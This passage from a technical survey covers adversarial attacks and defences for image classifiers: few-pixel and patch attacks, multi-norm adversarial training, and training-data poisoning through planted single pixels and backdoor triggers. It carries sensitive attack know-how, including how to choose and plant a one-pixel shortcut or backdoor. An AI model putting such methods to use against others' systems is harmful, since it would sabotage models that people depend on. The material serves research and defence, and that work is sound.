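An attacker who may change 25 pixels or more can also use a 5×5 patch, so sTRADES keeps at most 26.7% accuracy at those budgets. Its lead over sAT may also be smaller than it seemed, but Zhong and Liu didn't run the patch attacks on sAT for CIFAR-10.

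These limits don't apply to one-pixel attacks, because an attacker with one pixel can't make a patch. Few-pixel training also gives some protection against patches. On CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy against two small patches from 1.7% to 46.7%, but on ImageNet-100 the gain is only six points. The other ImageNet-100 results, including 75.8% for sTRADES, come from the same free search, so nobody should rely on them until someone has tested those models against patches too.

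### Why the free search missed so much

Part of the reason is probably the attack's settings. The patch version of sPGD takes steps 20 times smaller than the few-pixel version and waits for 50 unchanged steps before restarting, instead of three. Zhong and Liu changed these settings one at a time in 5×5 patch attacks on sTRADES:

| Settings | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Patch settings | 26.7% |
| Colour steps as large as in the few-pixel attack | 58.1% |
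| Position steps as large as in the few-pixel attack | 35.1% |
| Restart after three unchanged steps | 36.1% |

The attack breaks only about half as many pictures with the larger colour steps as with the small ones, yet the few-pixel tests of sAT and sTRADES used the larger steps. Zhong and Liu tried smaller steps in few-pixel attacks, but on a model trained with an l1 limit, where step size hardly mattered. Their smallest step was still five times the patch setting. An obvious experiment is to run the few-pixel attack on sAT and sTRADES with the small steps.

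The patch results also show that the gradients of these models can still help an attacker. On sTRADES, sPGD does much worse than Sparse-RS at choosing 20 free pixels, but much better at placing a 5×5 patch, where it leaves 26.7% robust accuracy and Sparse-RS leaves 56.4%. Summing the gradients over a patch may average out some of the errors for individual pixels.

A developer can use patches to improve a few-pixel test in two ways. The simpler way is to run patch attacks that fit within the pixel budget and count every success. One 2×2 patch fits a budget of five pixels, one 3×3 patch fits ten, and two 3×3 patches fit 20. The other way is to start the few-pixel search from the best patch found so far, then let the search move individual pixels.

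For 2×2 patches, one can try every combination of extreme colours. Each picture has 961 patch positions with 4,096 colourings each, or about 3.9 million possible changes. At 100,000 classifications a second, testing 1,000 pictures would take about 11 hours. This search would find weaknesses to such patches without using gradients.

Newer patch attacks may expose more failures. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) introduces ATOS, a white-box attack that can group neighbouring pixels and limit how much each value changes.

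### Training on patches that move

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained classifiers on 8×8 patches, which cover 64 pixels of a 32×32 picture. Their attack, which Zhong and Liu call LOAP, improves the patch's colours and position together:

1. Put a patch with random colours at a random position outside the central 10×10 pixels.
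2. Change the colours by a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Try moving the patch two pixels up, down, left or right.
4. Make the move that increases the loss most, or leave the patch where it is if none does.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Half of each training batch is clean, and the other half contains patches from 25 rounds of this attack. A version that uses less compute tries only one random direction in step 3.

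Rao and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 1,273 traffic signs. They ran the four-direction attack 33 times on each picture, with either 100 or 1,000 rounds, and counted the model as fooled if any run succeeded. The table converts their error rates into accuracies.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
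| Patches with random colours | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Attack at a fixed position | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| Attack at random positions | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Attack that tries one direction | 91.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| Attack that tries four directions | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

Training on pictures partly covered with random colours clearly protects less well than training on attacked ones. Training with the patch in a fixed position is little better, because the attacker can put it somewhere else. None of the methods noticeably lowers accuracy on clean images, perhaps because half of each batch is clean and the patch never covers the centre.

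Searching for the patch's position is less clearly worthwhile. Trying four directions takes five times as many forward passes through the network as leaving the patch where it is. When Rao and colleagues allowed every method 50 passes per picture, training at random positions reached 64.3% on CIFAR-10, better than any model in the table. On the signs, the one-direction search still led, 89.6% to 80.0%. A developer with limited computing time has reason to compare both on their own data.

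Weak tests also make these models look more robust than they are. With 50 rounds and three runs per picture, the best CIFAR-10 model in the table appears to have an accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 54.9% under a stronger test.

Zhong and Liu later trained their own models on LOAP and attacked them with the patch version of sAA. On ImageNet-100, a LOAP-trained model kept 72.4% accuracy against two 10×10 LOAP patches, but 0.0% against sAA. On CIFAR-10, a LOAP-trained model kept 36.0% against one 5×5 patch, compared with 55.9% for the model trained on sPGD patches.

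LOAP is still worth including in a test. Against the ImageNet-100 sAT model, it lowered accuracy to 10.2% with one 14×14 patch, while sAA lowered it only to 14.6%.

### From image files to stickers

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can't compute a new patch for every photograph. The closest digital equivalent is a universal patch, which uses the same colours on every picture. Rao and colleagues made one for CIFAR-10, meant to push every picture towards a single class. It raised the ordinary model's error rate to 74.8%, but the model trained on four-direction attacks had an error rate of only 9.1%, barely above its 8.8% on clean pictures. Patches designed for each picture were far more damaging, so digital tests that use them may overstate the danger from a universal sticker.

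The tests may understate the threat from real stickers. Rao and colleagues kept their patches away from the centre of the image, where a road sign usually is, while a real sticker would be on the sign itself. A sticker also covers more pixels as the camera gets closer, and may soon exceed the patch size used in training.

Neither group printed a patch and photographed it. A camera would capture a printed patch from different distances and angles and in different light, which would change its colours and blur them into neighbouring pixels. A developer who expects attacks with printed patches should vary the size, angle and brightness of the training patches, allow them to cover part of the object, and test the finished model with printed ones.

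A patch can also be faint. Zhong and Liu attacked an undefended ImageNet-100 network with a round mark of 208 pixels, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. This lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 44.2%, and a limit of 64 levels lowered it to 8.8%. A larger mark, shaped like a letter A and covering 1,747 pixels, lowered accuracy to 2.0% with the 8-level limit.

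## Attacks on the whole image, and training against several kinds at once

Someone who can alter one pixel of an image file can usually alter all of them. If a few-pixel attack fails, that attacker can add faint noise to the whole picture, rotate it, or both. Apparently no one has published a test of sAT or sTRADES, the two main few-pixel defences, against l-infinity, l2 or l1 attacks. Results from related models suggest that few-pixel training gives only limited protection against these attacks. Training on several kinds of attack at once protects more broadly, but it lowers accuracy somewhat, and the published methods train on l1 attacks instead of few-pixel ones.

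### What nobody has tested

Zhong and Liu attacked their trained models with few-pixel, row and patch changes, and Zhong and colleagues attacked theirs only with few-pixel changes. Neither group tested attacks on the whole image, though doing so would take little computation. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks for l-infinity and l2 limits, needs about as much computation as sAA, which took two and a half hours for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

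Robustness to few-pixel attacks guarantees little robustness to attacks on the whole image. Suppose a linear classifier scores the correct class 1 point above the next class, and changing any one pixel across its full range lowers that lead by at most 0.099. Changing ten pixels can then lower it by at most 0.99, so every ten-pixel attack fails. But if all 1,024 pixels have that much weight, moving each by 8/255 of its range in the worst direction lowers the lead by about 3.2, roughly three times what an attacker needs to change the prediction.

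In the most direct test so far, Kantchelian and colleagues hardened boosted decision trees against few-pixel changes, and the trees became easier to fool than ordinary ones under the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. For neural networks, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training in Defending against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2020) compares three attacks on handwritten digits. JSMA uses gradients to pick a few pixels, while the other two make l-infinity and l2 changes. Training on one attack helped against that attack but had a limited effect on the others. The attacker in these tests had no access to the defended network and prepared the altered pictures on a different one, so a white-box attacker would probably do more damage.

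### Few-pixel training with and without a visibility limit

When Croce and Hein trained networks on few-pixel attacks in 2019, they also designed an attack that changes more pixels but is hard to see. It may replace a colour value x with

$$(1+\lambda\sigma)\,x, \qquad -\kappa \le \lambda \le \kappa$$

The attacker chooses one λ for each pixel, so the pixel's three colour values rise or fall together and the hue stays roughly the same. κ limits the attack as a whole, and σ depends on the pixel's surroundings. To find σ, the attack computes the standard deviation of the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, does the same vertically, and takes the square root of the smaller result. A pixel in a plain blue sky has a σ of zero, so the attack can't change it. The same is true of a pixel on a straight horizontal or vertical edge, where a change would stand out.

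For example, if a colour value is 0.5 and the two standard deviations are 0.16 and 0.09, then σ is 0.3. With κ at 0.4, the value can move by at most 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 15 levels out of 255.

Croce and Hein trained one CIFAR-10 network on ordinary few-pixel attacks and another on the faint ones. The table gives each network's accuracy on 500 pictures under the most damaging attack they tried.

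| Training | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels, any colour | 100 pixels, faint changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| Few-pixel attacks | 82.3% | 46.0% | 34.6% |
| Faint attacks | 76.2% | 5.6% | 62.8% |
| l-infinity attacks | 79.9% | 10.8% | 50.4% |
| l2 attacks | 80.4% | 13.8% | 53.2% |

Few-pixel training helped a little against the faint changes, but l-infinity and l2 training helped far more. Training on faint changes gave almost no protection against attacks that change ten pixels to any colour. The 46.0% is probably too high as well, because Croce and Hein trained that network on PGD0. Two networks that Zhong and Liu trained on the same attack kept only 15.1% and 13.9% when sAA could change ten pixels.

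These faint attacks still leave nine tenths of the image unchanged, so they only partly substitute for a test that changes every pixel.

### Why one kind of robustness can cost another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in some settings no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. Their setting has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and two sorts of evidence about the class:

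- One strong feature equals the class label with probability p₀ and its opposite otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +η or −η, depending on the class. The mean η is small, but together the weak features are informative.

Take 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02, and let the strong feature be right 95% of the time. The average of the weak features then has a mean of 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. One attacker may change a single feature by up to 2. Another may change every feature by up to 0.04. Here is how two simple classifiers do:

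| The classifier uses | No attack | One feature, by up to 2 | Every feature, by up to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the strong feature | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| the average of the weak features | 97.7% | 97.6% | 2.3% |

The one-feature attacker can change the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the average of the weak features by only 0.0002. The other attacker can't reverse the strong feature but can move the weak features' average by 0.04, from one class's mean to the other's.

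Even a classifier that uses both strong and weak features can't withstand both attacks. If the one-feature attacker reverses the strong feature of an input from class +1, the strong feature looks like class −1 and the weak ones still look like class +1. If the other attacker raises every weak feature of an input from class −1 by 0.04, the result looks the same. The two altered inputs follow exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same happens with the classes swapped.

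Every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%, no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh state this for an l-infinity limit of 2η and an l1 limit of 2. The l1 attacker in this argument changes only one feature, so the result also covers a one-variable attack of size 2.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumptions that each weak feature is almost useless on its own and that the attacks are large enough to completely reverse each kind of evidence. If the attacker in the example could move every feature by only 0.01, the classifier that averages the weak features would keep 84% accuracy under that attack and 97.6% under the one-feature attack, so the conflict would mostly disappear. The theorem shows that a conflict is possible, but Tramèr and Boneh say their data are much simpler than real data, so only experiments can show how severe the conflict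 is for pictures.

### The trade-off on real pictures

Tramèr and Boneh trained some networks on one kind of attack and others on two. For CIFAR-10, they used an l-infinity limit of 4/255, half the usual value, and an l1 limit of about 7.8. They also used rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels.

Rotations fall outside all the usual limits. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, often by a lot, although a person still sees the same object. Fog or a change in lighting can also shift every colour value by far more than eight levels.

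The table gives the accuracy on 1,000 pictures when the attacker may use whichever of the two attacks works on each picture. The last column is the lower of the two accuracies when each attack has its own network, which is the best one could hope for if there were no trade-off.

| Pictures and attacks | Trained on l-infinity only | Trained on the other attack only | Trained on the worse of the two | No trade-off |
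|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 | 16.4% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and rotation | 8.7% | 0.0% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| MNIST, l-infinity and rotation | 0.2% | 0.0% | 83.8% | 91.4% |

Training on only one attack leaves a network badly exposed in five of the six cases. The exception is the network trained on l1 attacks, which kept 53.4% accuracy under the l-infinity attack, compared with 71.0% for the network trained on that attack. This result is mildly encouraging for few-pixel training, since few-pixel and l1 attacks are related. But unlike a few-pixel attack, an l1 attack can also spread its change over the whole picture.

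Training on both attacks brings accuracy within five to eight points of the ideal, so the conflict exists on these pictures but is much milder than in the theorem.

Results were much worse on MNIST with l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together. The best network kept only about 52% accuracy, partly because of gradient masking. Networks trained on l-infinity attacks learn to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are black, and an l-infinity change of 0.3 isn't enough to lift them over it. A few-pixel attack can pass the threshold by turning a black pixel white, but a gradient attack can't detect this because the slope at black is zero. This also explains why Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network looked safe under SparseFool but failed on every picture under CornerSearch. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on all three attacks also learned to ignore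 values below a threshold.

### Attacks that combine several changes

An attacker can combine noise and rotation. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attacks that use part of each limit, such as half the permitted rotation with half the permitted noise. They ran these on the networks trained on the worse of the two attacks.

| Pictures and attacks | Either attack | Attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
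| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, l-infinity and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Combining two kinds of noise gains the attacker little, as expected for a nearly linear model. If the full l-infinity change lowers the correct class's lead by 0.9 and the full l1 change lowers it by 0.7, then half of each lowers it by 0.8, less than l-infinity alone. This reasoning doesn't apply when noise is combined with a rotation, because the rotation changes which parts of the picture the noise acts on. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in their two-class setting, combining noise with a rotation is stronger than using either alone, even against a linear classifier.

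*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) combines norms within one picture by choosing the most damaging kind of change for each pixel. A developer who has tested each attack on its own should therefore also test combinations, especially if the attacker can move or rotate the picture.

Ordinary damage such as blur raises a similar problem without any attacker. Tramèr and Boneh cite earlier measurements in which no classifier did best on every kind of damage. Nobody appears to have published such measurements for sAT or sTRADES either.

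### Training on the worst attack, the average, or one joint step

Tramèr and Boneh warn that running a few-pixel defence alongside an l-infinity defence and combining their answers may produce a system that resists neither attack. If the system accepts the more confident answer, for example, an attacker only needs to make the more vulnerable network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

The usual remedy is to train one network on several attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this. Suppose three attacks on a picture give losses of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.4. Training on the worst uses only the picture with the loss of 2.0. Training on the average uses all three altered pictures, with a mean loss of 1.3. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the sets of changes that the different attacks permit, the two objectives are

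$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_i \max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_i \max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Each method has to run every attack on every picture. The attacks also work separately, so none can build on what another has found.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the attacks into one, called multi steepest descent or MSD. At each step, it computes the gradient once and tries three moves from the current altered picture:

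1. The l-infinity move shifts every value by the same small amount, in the direction that raises the loss.
2. The l2 move follows the gradient itself, so values with steeper slopes move further.
3. The l1 move changes only the values with the steepest slopes.

After each trial move, the attack pulls the result back inside that norm's limit. It keeps the result with the highest loss and starts the next step from there, so one attack may switch between norms several times.

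The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with limits of 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. The last column counts a picture only if the network withstood every attack on it.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Worst of three | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average of three | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
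| Joint step (MSD) | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with l-infinity training, the joint step triples accuracy under all attacks, from 15.6% to 47.0%. It lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and accuracy under l-infinity attacks by 2.7 points. On MNIST, it reached 58.4% under all attacks, compared with 42.1% for training on the worst attack and 34.9% for training on the average over attacks.

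Maini and colleagues also found the joint step easier to tune than training on the worst attack. On MNIST, about 40% of the settings they tried for the joint step gave more than 50% accuracy under a set of four attacks, while only 10% of the settings for training on the worst attack gave more than 40% accuracy. Most of the failures came from the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients, and nearly all the networks had looked good under gradient attacks alone.

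Mixing attacks has not always worked. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) concludes that adding several kinds of altered pictures to the training data barely improved robustness across norms. The result evidently depends on how the training combines the attacks and how strong they are.

### Adapting a network that is already robust

In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) started with a network trained on l-infinity attacks and trained it for only three more passes through the data. Their method, E-AT, alternates between l1 and l-infinity attacks and leaves out l2.

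They justify leaving out l2 with geometry. On CIFAR-10, every change with an l2 size of up to about 0.22 lies within either the usual l1 limit of 12 or the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255. That falls short of the usual l2 limit of 0.5. But a linear classifier that withstands two changes also withstands every weighted average of them. These averages include every change with an l2 size of up to

$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{382.5-0.5+0.25}} \approx 0.61$$

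where ε₁ and ε∞ are the two limits and α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. A linear classifier that resists both kinds of attack therefore gets the l2 protection free. Croce and Hein expect this to hold approximately for neural networks, which are linear in pieces, and their results support it.

They compared E-AT with the other methods on the same starting network, a PreActResNet-18. SAT in this table is stochastic adversarial training, which picks one of the three norms at random for each batch. (It has nothing to do with sAT.)

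| Method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 s |
| Random norm (SAT) | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 s |
| Average of three | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 s |
| Worst of three | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 s |
| Joint step (MSD) | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 s |
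| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 s |

All five methods lower l-infinity accuracy by three to five points and raise accuracy under l1 attacks by about 40 points. The joint step leads training on the worst attack by only 0.4 points here, which is within the variation between runs, compared with 12 points in Maini and colleagues' experiment. Starting from a robust network may make training on the worst attack more stable. The methods are so close in accuracy that the choice depends on training time, and E-AT takes about half as long as the joint step. Picking a norm at random is nearly as good and even simpler.

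The method also works on larger networks. Three passes raised the accuracy of WideResNet-70-16, a very large CIFAR-10 network, to more than 51% under all three attacks, and one pass was enough on ImageNet.

Researchers have since proposed several alternatives. *RAMP* (2024) has the same goal of robustness to several norms. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) introduces a method called ERMC and reports better results than E-AT. *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) adds a technique called SNAP to TRADES. SNAP improves robustness across the three norms and lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 82.1% to 80.9%.

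A developer who needs proof of robustness can train for it directly. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) trains on guaranteed limits on the loss instead of on attacks. It uses a weighted sum of the l2 and l-infinity losses, the larger of the two, or l2 for half of each batch and l-infinity for the other half. Splitting the batch this way halves the computation. None of these versions trains on few-pixel changes.

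### Adding few-pixel attacks to the mixture

Maini and colleagues deliberately left few-pixel attacks out of training. Changing 12 colour values adds at most 12 to the l1 size, so an l1 limit of 12 covers every such change. They still tested with two few-pixel attacks, salt-and-pepper noise and the Pointwise Attack, and counted the results in the l1 column. Croce and Hein tested their fine-tuned networks only with gradient attacks under the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms.

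Relying on l1 robustness to cover one-pixel attacks is reasonable, because the l1 limit of 12 allows four colour pixels to change fully. E-AT's one-pixel accuracy is therefore probably at least close to its l1 accuracy of 48.7%, unless the gradient attacks missed many successful changes. This reasoning doesn't extend to larger pixel budgets, since covering 20 colour pixels would take an l1 limit of 60, five times the usual one.

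A developer who needs protection against both dense and 20-pixel attacks could choose between sPGD and an l-infinity attack at random for each batch. This adds little to the training time. Training on whichever attack produces the higher loss on each picture would take longer. If sPGD may change 120 pixels, as in sTRADES, it could produce the higher loss on almost every picture, and the network would then rarely train on l-infinity changes.

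The joint step looks like a poor fit for few-pixel attacks because, like PGD0, it would lose most of an l-infinity move when it limited the change to 20 pixels.

Whichever method the developer uses, the final test should add dense attacks to sAA and GRS.

### When a narrow defence is enough

Defending against only one kind of attack makes sense if something outside the model prevents the others. Suppose a plant authenticates 51 of its 52 sensors, but one old instrument can't sign its readings. An intruder who takes over that instrument controls only one variable, so training against changes to all 52 would reduce accuracy to defend against attacks that can't happen.

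On CIFAR-10, the sTRADES network trained for ten-pixel attacks classifies 89.8% of clean pictures correctly, while the E-AT network, which has the broader defence, classifies 82.7%. Both are PreActResNet-18s, though their training differs in other ways. E-AT also classifies 44.3% of pictures with l-infinity noise correctly. Even if sTRADES failed on every such picture, it would still give more right answers overall than E-AT as long as fewer than about one picture in seven contained this noise and the rest were clean. This treats all mistakes as equally serious. In a security system, the attacked picture is often the one that matters, and E-AT is then the better choice.

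The one-pixel limit is much harder to justify for image files, where the attacker has access to every pixel and chooses to change only one. Faint noise over the whole picture is also harder to see than one bright dot.

In their 2019 paper, Croce and Hein argue the opposite. They consider slight changes to every pixel quite unrealistic, and compare few-pixel attacks to failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. Their argument is convincing for a camera pointed at a physical scene, where dirt or a sticker covers only part of the view, but less so for a website where anyone can upload an edited file.

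Faults such as a dead camera pixel or a stuck sensor are the easiest case for a narrow defence, because no attacker picks the most damaging value. A model that resists the worst one-pixel or one-variable change therefore has more protection than it needs against them.

An attacker who controls only one input may still alter several of the numbers the model receives. If the software subtracts the average of all the sensors from each reading, one false reading changes every number the model receives. Resizing a photograph can spread one altered pixel over several. An intruder who heats a tank instead of tampering with its thermometer may also change the pressure and flow readings, and all the readings will be genuine. The developer should therefore make the change where the attacker would, before any processing, and count how many of the model's inputs change.

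In a real plant, all the sensors also drift and pick up noise at once, so a developer with a narrow defence should still test it against noise recorded by those sensors.

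## Single pixels altered in the training data

Training pictures often come from the web or from contributors whom the developer can't check. Someone who can alter them can plant a pixel that the network learns to rely on, to make the model useless on ordinary pictures or to give it a secret weakness. Adversarial training at the usual limits often fails to stop either attack, and it can make the secret weakness easier to plant.

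### One planted pixel for each class

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) present their method as protection for people who don't want companies to train on their pictures. They change one pixel in every training picture and leave the labels alone. The changed pixel has the same colour and position in all pictures of a class. For example, every cat picture might get a yellow pixel at column 5, row 12, and every ship picture a black one at column 20, row 3.

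To choose the pixel for a class, they try all 8,192 combinations of position and extreme colour and give each a score:

$$G = \frac{\text{mean of } D}{\text{variance of } D}$$

D is the difference between the new colour and a picture's original colour, added up over red, green and blue. The mean and variance are taken over all pictures of the class. Suppose white at one position differs from the originals by 2.0 on average, with a variance of 0.5, for a score of 2.0/0.5 = 4. Black at another position differs by only 1.5 on average, but with a variance of 0.1, so it scores 1.5/0.1 = 15 and the search chooses it. The low variance means that the pixel stands out in nearly every picture. The search takes about 30 seconds on CIFAR-10 and needs no network.

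The table shows accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures, where guessing gives 10%.

| Network | Trained on ordinary pictures | Trained with planted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 70.3% | 22.2% |
| Small transformer (CCT) | 89.0% | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.1% | 12.8% |

On 100 classes of ImageNet, where the planted pixel is one in 50,176, a ResNet-18 fell from 76.2% to 9.7%.

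The altered pixel does so much damage because it predicts the label perfectly. A network can fit the training data with a very simple rule based on that pixel. The loss is then close to zero, so little gradient remains for learning what a cat looks like. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the network's weights had moved much less from their starting values than they do in training on ordinary pictures.

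Wu and colleagues also transferred the pixel changes to other pictures at random. The network gave the transferred pixel's label in 72.4% of cases. A network trained on ordinary pictures did so in 9.8%, about the rate expected from guessing.

The altered pixel's position matters more than its colour. Test accuracy was 46.2% when the position was fixed and the colour random, but 85.3% when the colour was fixed and the position varied. Varying the position therefore removed most of the harm.

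A developer who sets aside part of the altered data for testing won't notice the problem, because the pixel predicts the labels there too. The test pictures have to come from another source to reveal it. Sensor data can contain a similar shortcut by accident, for example if an instrument always read zero on the days engineers recorded a particular fault.

### Why the usual limits are too small

Adversarial training stops a network from relying on a clue only if the training attack can erase or fake that clue. Suppose the planted pixel is white where the original was black. An l-infinity attack with a limit of 8/255 can darken it only to 0.97, which is still easy to tell from black. An l2 attack that uses its whole limit on this pixel can darken it to 0.71 with a limit of 0.5 and to 0.42 with a limit of 1. With a limit of 2, it can restore the black, because the largest possible one-pixel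 change has an l2 size of 1.73.

Wu and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 fit these sizes well:

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Planted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 82.7% | 11.1% |
| l2, 0.5 | 87.7% | 43.3% |
| l2, 1 | 82.6% | 50.3% |
| l2, 2 | 73.5% | 73.7% |

Adversarial training with an l2 limit of 2 stops the planted pixels from reducing accuracy, but the network then misclassifies about a quarter of pictures even when its training data has no planted pixels. L-infinity training does slightly worse than no adversarial training, probably because the attack makes the object harder to recognise but barely changes the planted pixel.

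The same l-infinity training does defeat an older method, error-minimising noise, which changes every pixel by at most 8/255. The training raises accuracy on that data from 19.6% to 83.0%. The noise fits within the training's l-infinity limit, so the training attack can cancel it.

Distorting the training pictures works better against a planted pixel. Cutout, which blanks out a random square in each picture, raised accuracy to 61.7%. RandAugment, which applies random distortions, raised it to 71.2%. Together they reached 79.7%, 15 points below the result on ordinary pictures. An attacker can respond by planting more pixels, and with two per picture, RandAugment reached only 46.5%. When Wu and colleagues combined one planted pixel with error-minimising noise, none of their nine training strategies exceeded 46.2%.

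### A pixel that triggers a chosen label

A model with a backdoor works normally until a picture contains the attacker's trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training digits, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals, and gave the copies a false label. They tried all 90 pairs of true and false digits. In every case, the classifier gave the false label on more than 99.9% of test digits with the bright pixel, while its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A test on ordinary digits would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

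Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, did the same with colour pictures. To CIFAR-10's 5,000 birds they added 500 planes that each had one grey pixel and the label "bird". The network then classified 89.8% of test planes with that pixel as birds, and was 92.3% accurate on ordinary pictures. With 250 added planes, the trigger worked on 74.2%. A brown pixel made the network classify cars as cats in 92.0% of cases with 500 added pictures and 83.3% with 250.

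*TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of backdoor attacks, found that most of them succeed about as often with a single-pixel trigger as with a larger one.

### Whether adversarial training makes backdoors easier to plant

In Weng, Lee and Wu's *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class and changes no labels, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. In the main experiments, 5% of all training pictures contain the trigger. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 pictures, or half of the target class.

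The next table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's label. The adversarial training used l-infinity attacks, with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Data | Trigger | Share of training pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 pixel | 5% | 12.2% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 pixel | 5% | 31.1% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3×3 pixels | 5% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
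| CIFAR-10 | 3×3 pixels | 1% | 15.2% | 88.9% |

Adversarial training more than doubled the success of a one-pixel trigger. In the altered pictures, the object and the trigger both indicate the correct label, and an ordinary network can do well by relying on the object. The training attack disrupts the object's finer details but can barely change the trigger, so the trigger is the more reliable clue. The published review from NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, favors this explanation over the claim of a general trade-off.

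Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, object that the result depends on the size and type of the training attack. They put a 3×3 trigger into 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. L-infinity training made the trigger more successful up to a limit of 12/255, but at 16/255 its success rate fell to almost zero and clean accuracy fell to about 70%. Weng and colleagues also tried 16/255, but their 3×3 trigger still worked every time, possibly because they had altered ten times as many pictures.

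Adversarial training can also protect against backdoors. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that it cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 0% and 5%. But it can also make backdoors easier to plant, depending on the trigger, the labels and the number of altered pictures, so a developer who trains adversarially on unchecked data should test for them.

Gao and colleagues had more success with spatial adversarial training, in which the attack shifts pixels to new positions instead of recolouring them. This distorts small triggers, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced the success rate of the 3×3 trigger from 100% to 3.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.2%. They then added l-infinity training at 2/255 to also defend against triggers spread over the whole image. The combination reduced the success rate of a 2×2 trigger from 100% to 1.8%, with a clean accuracy of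 81.5%. They tested no smaller trigger, so the effect on a single-pixel trigger is unknown.

### Few-pixel training has apparently not been tried

Tran and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a classifier robust to l0 changes would not learn a backdoor of only a few pixels. The two main methods for training against few-pixel attacks, sAT and sTRADES, now provide some of that robustness, but apparently no one has published a test of either on training data with planted pixels.

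There is good reason to expect adversarial training to help. If sPGD, the training attack, recolours the grey pixel in a plane labelled "bird", the network classifies the picture as a plane, which counts as an error. The attack can also add a grey pixel to an ordinary plane, so that the network wrongly classifies it as a bird. Training on both kinds of altered picture teaches the network not to rely on the grey pixel. The same reasoning applies to the One-Pixel Shortcut.

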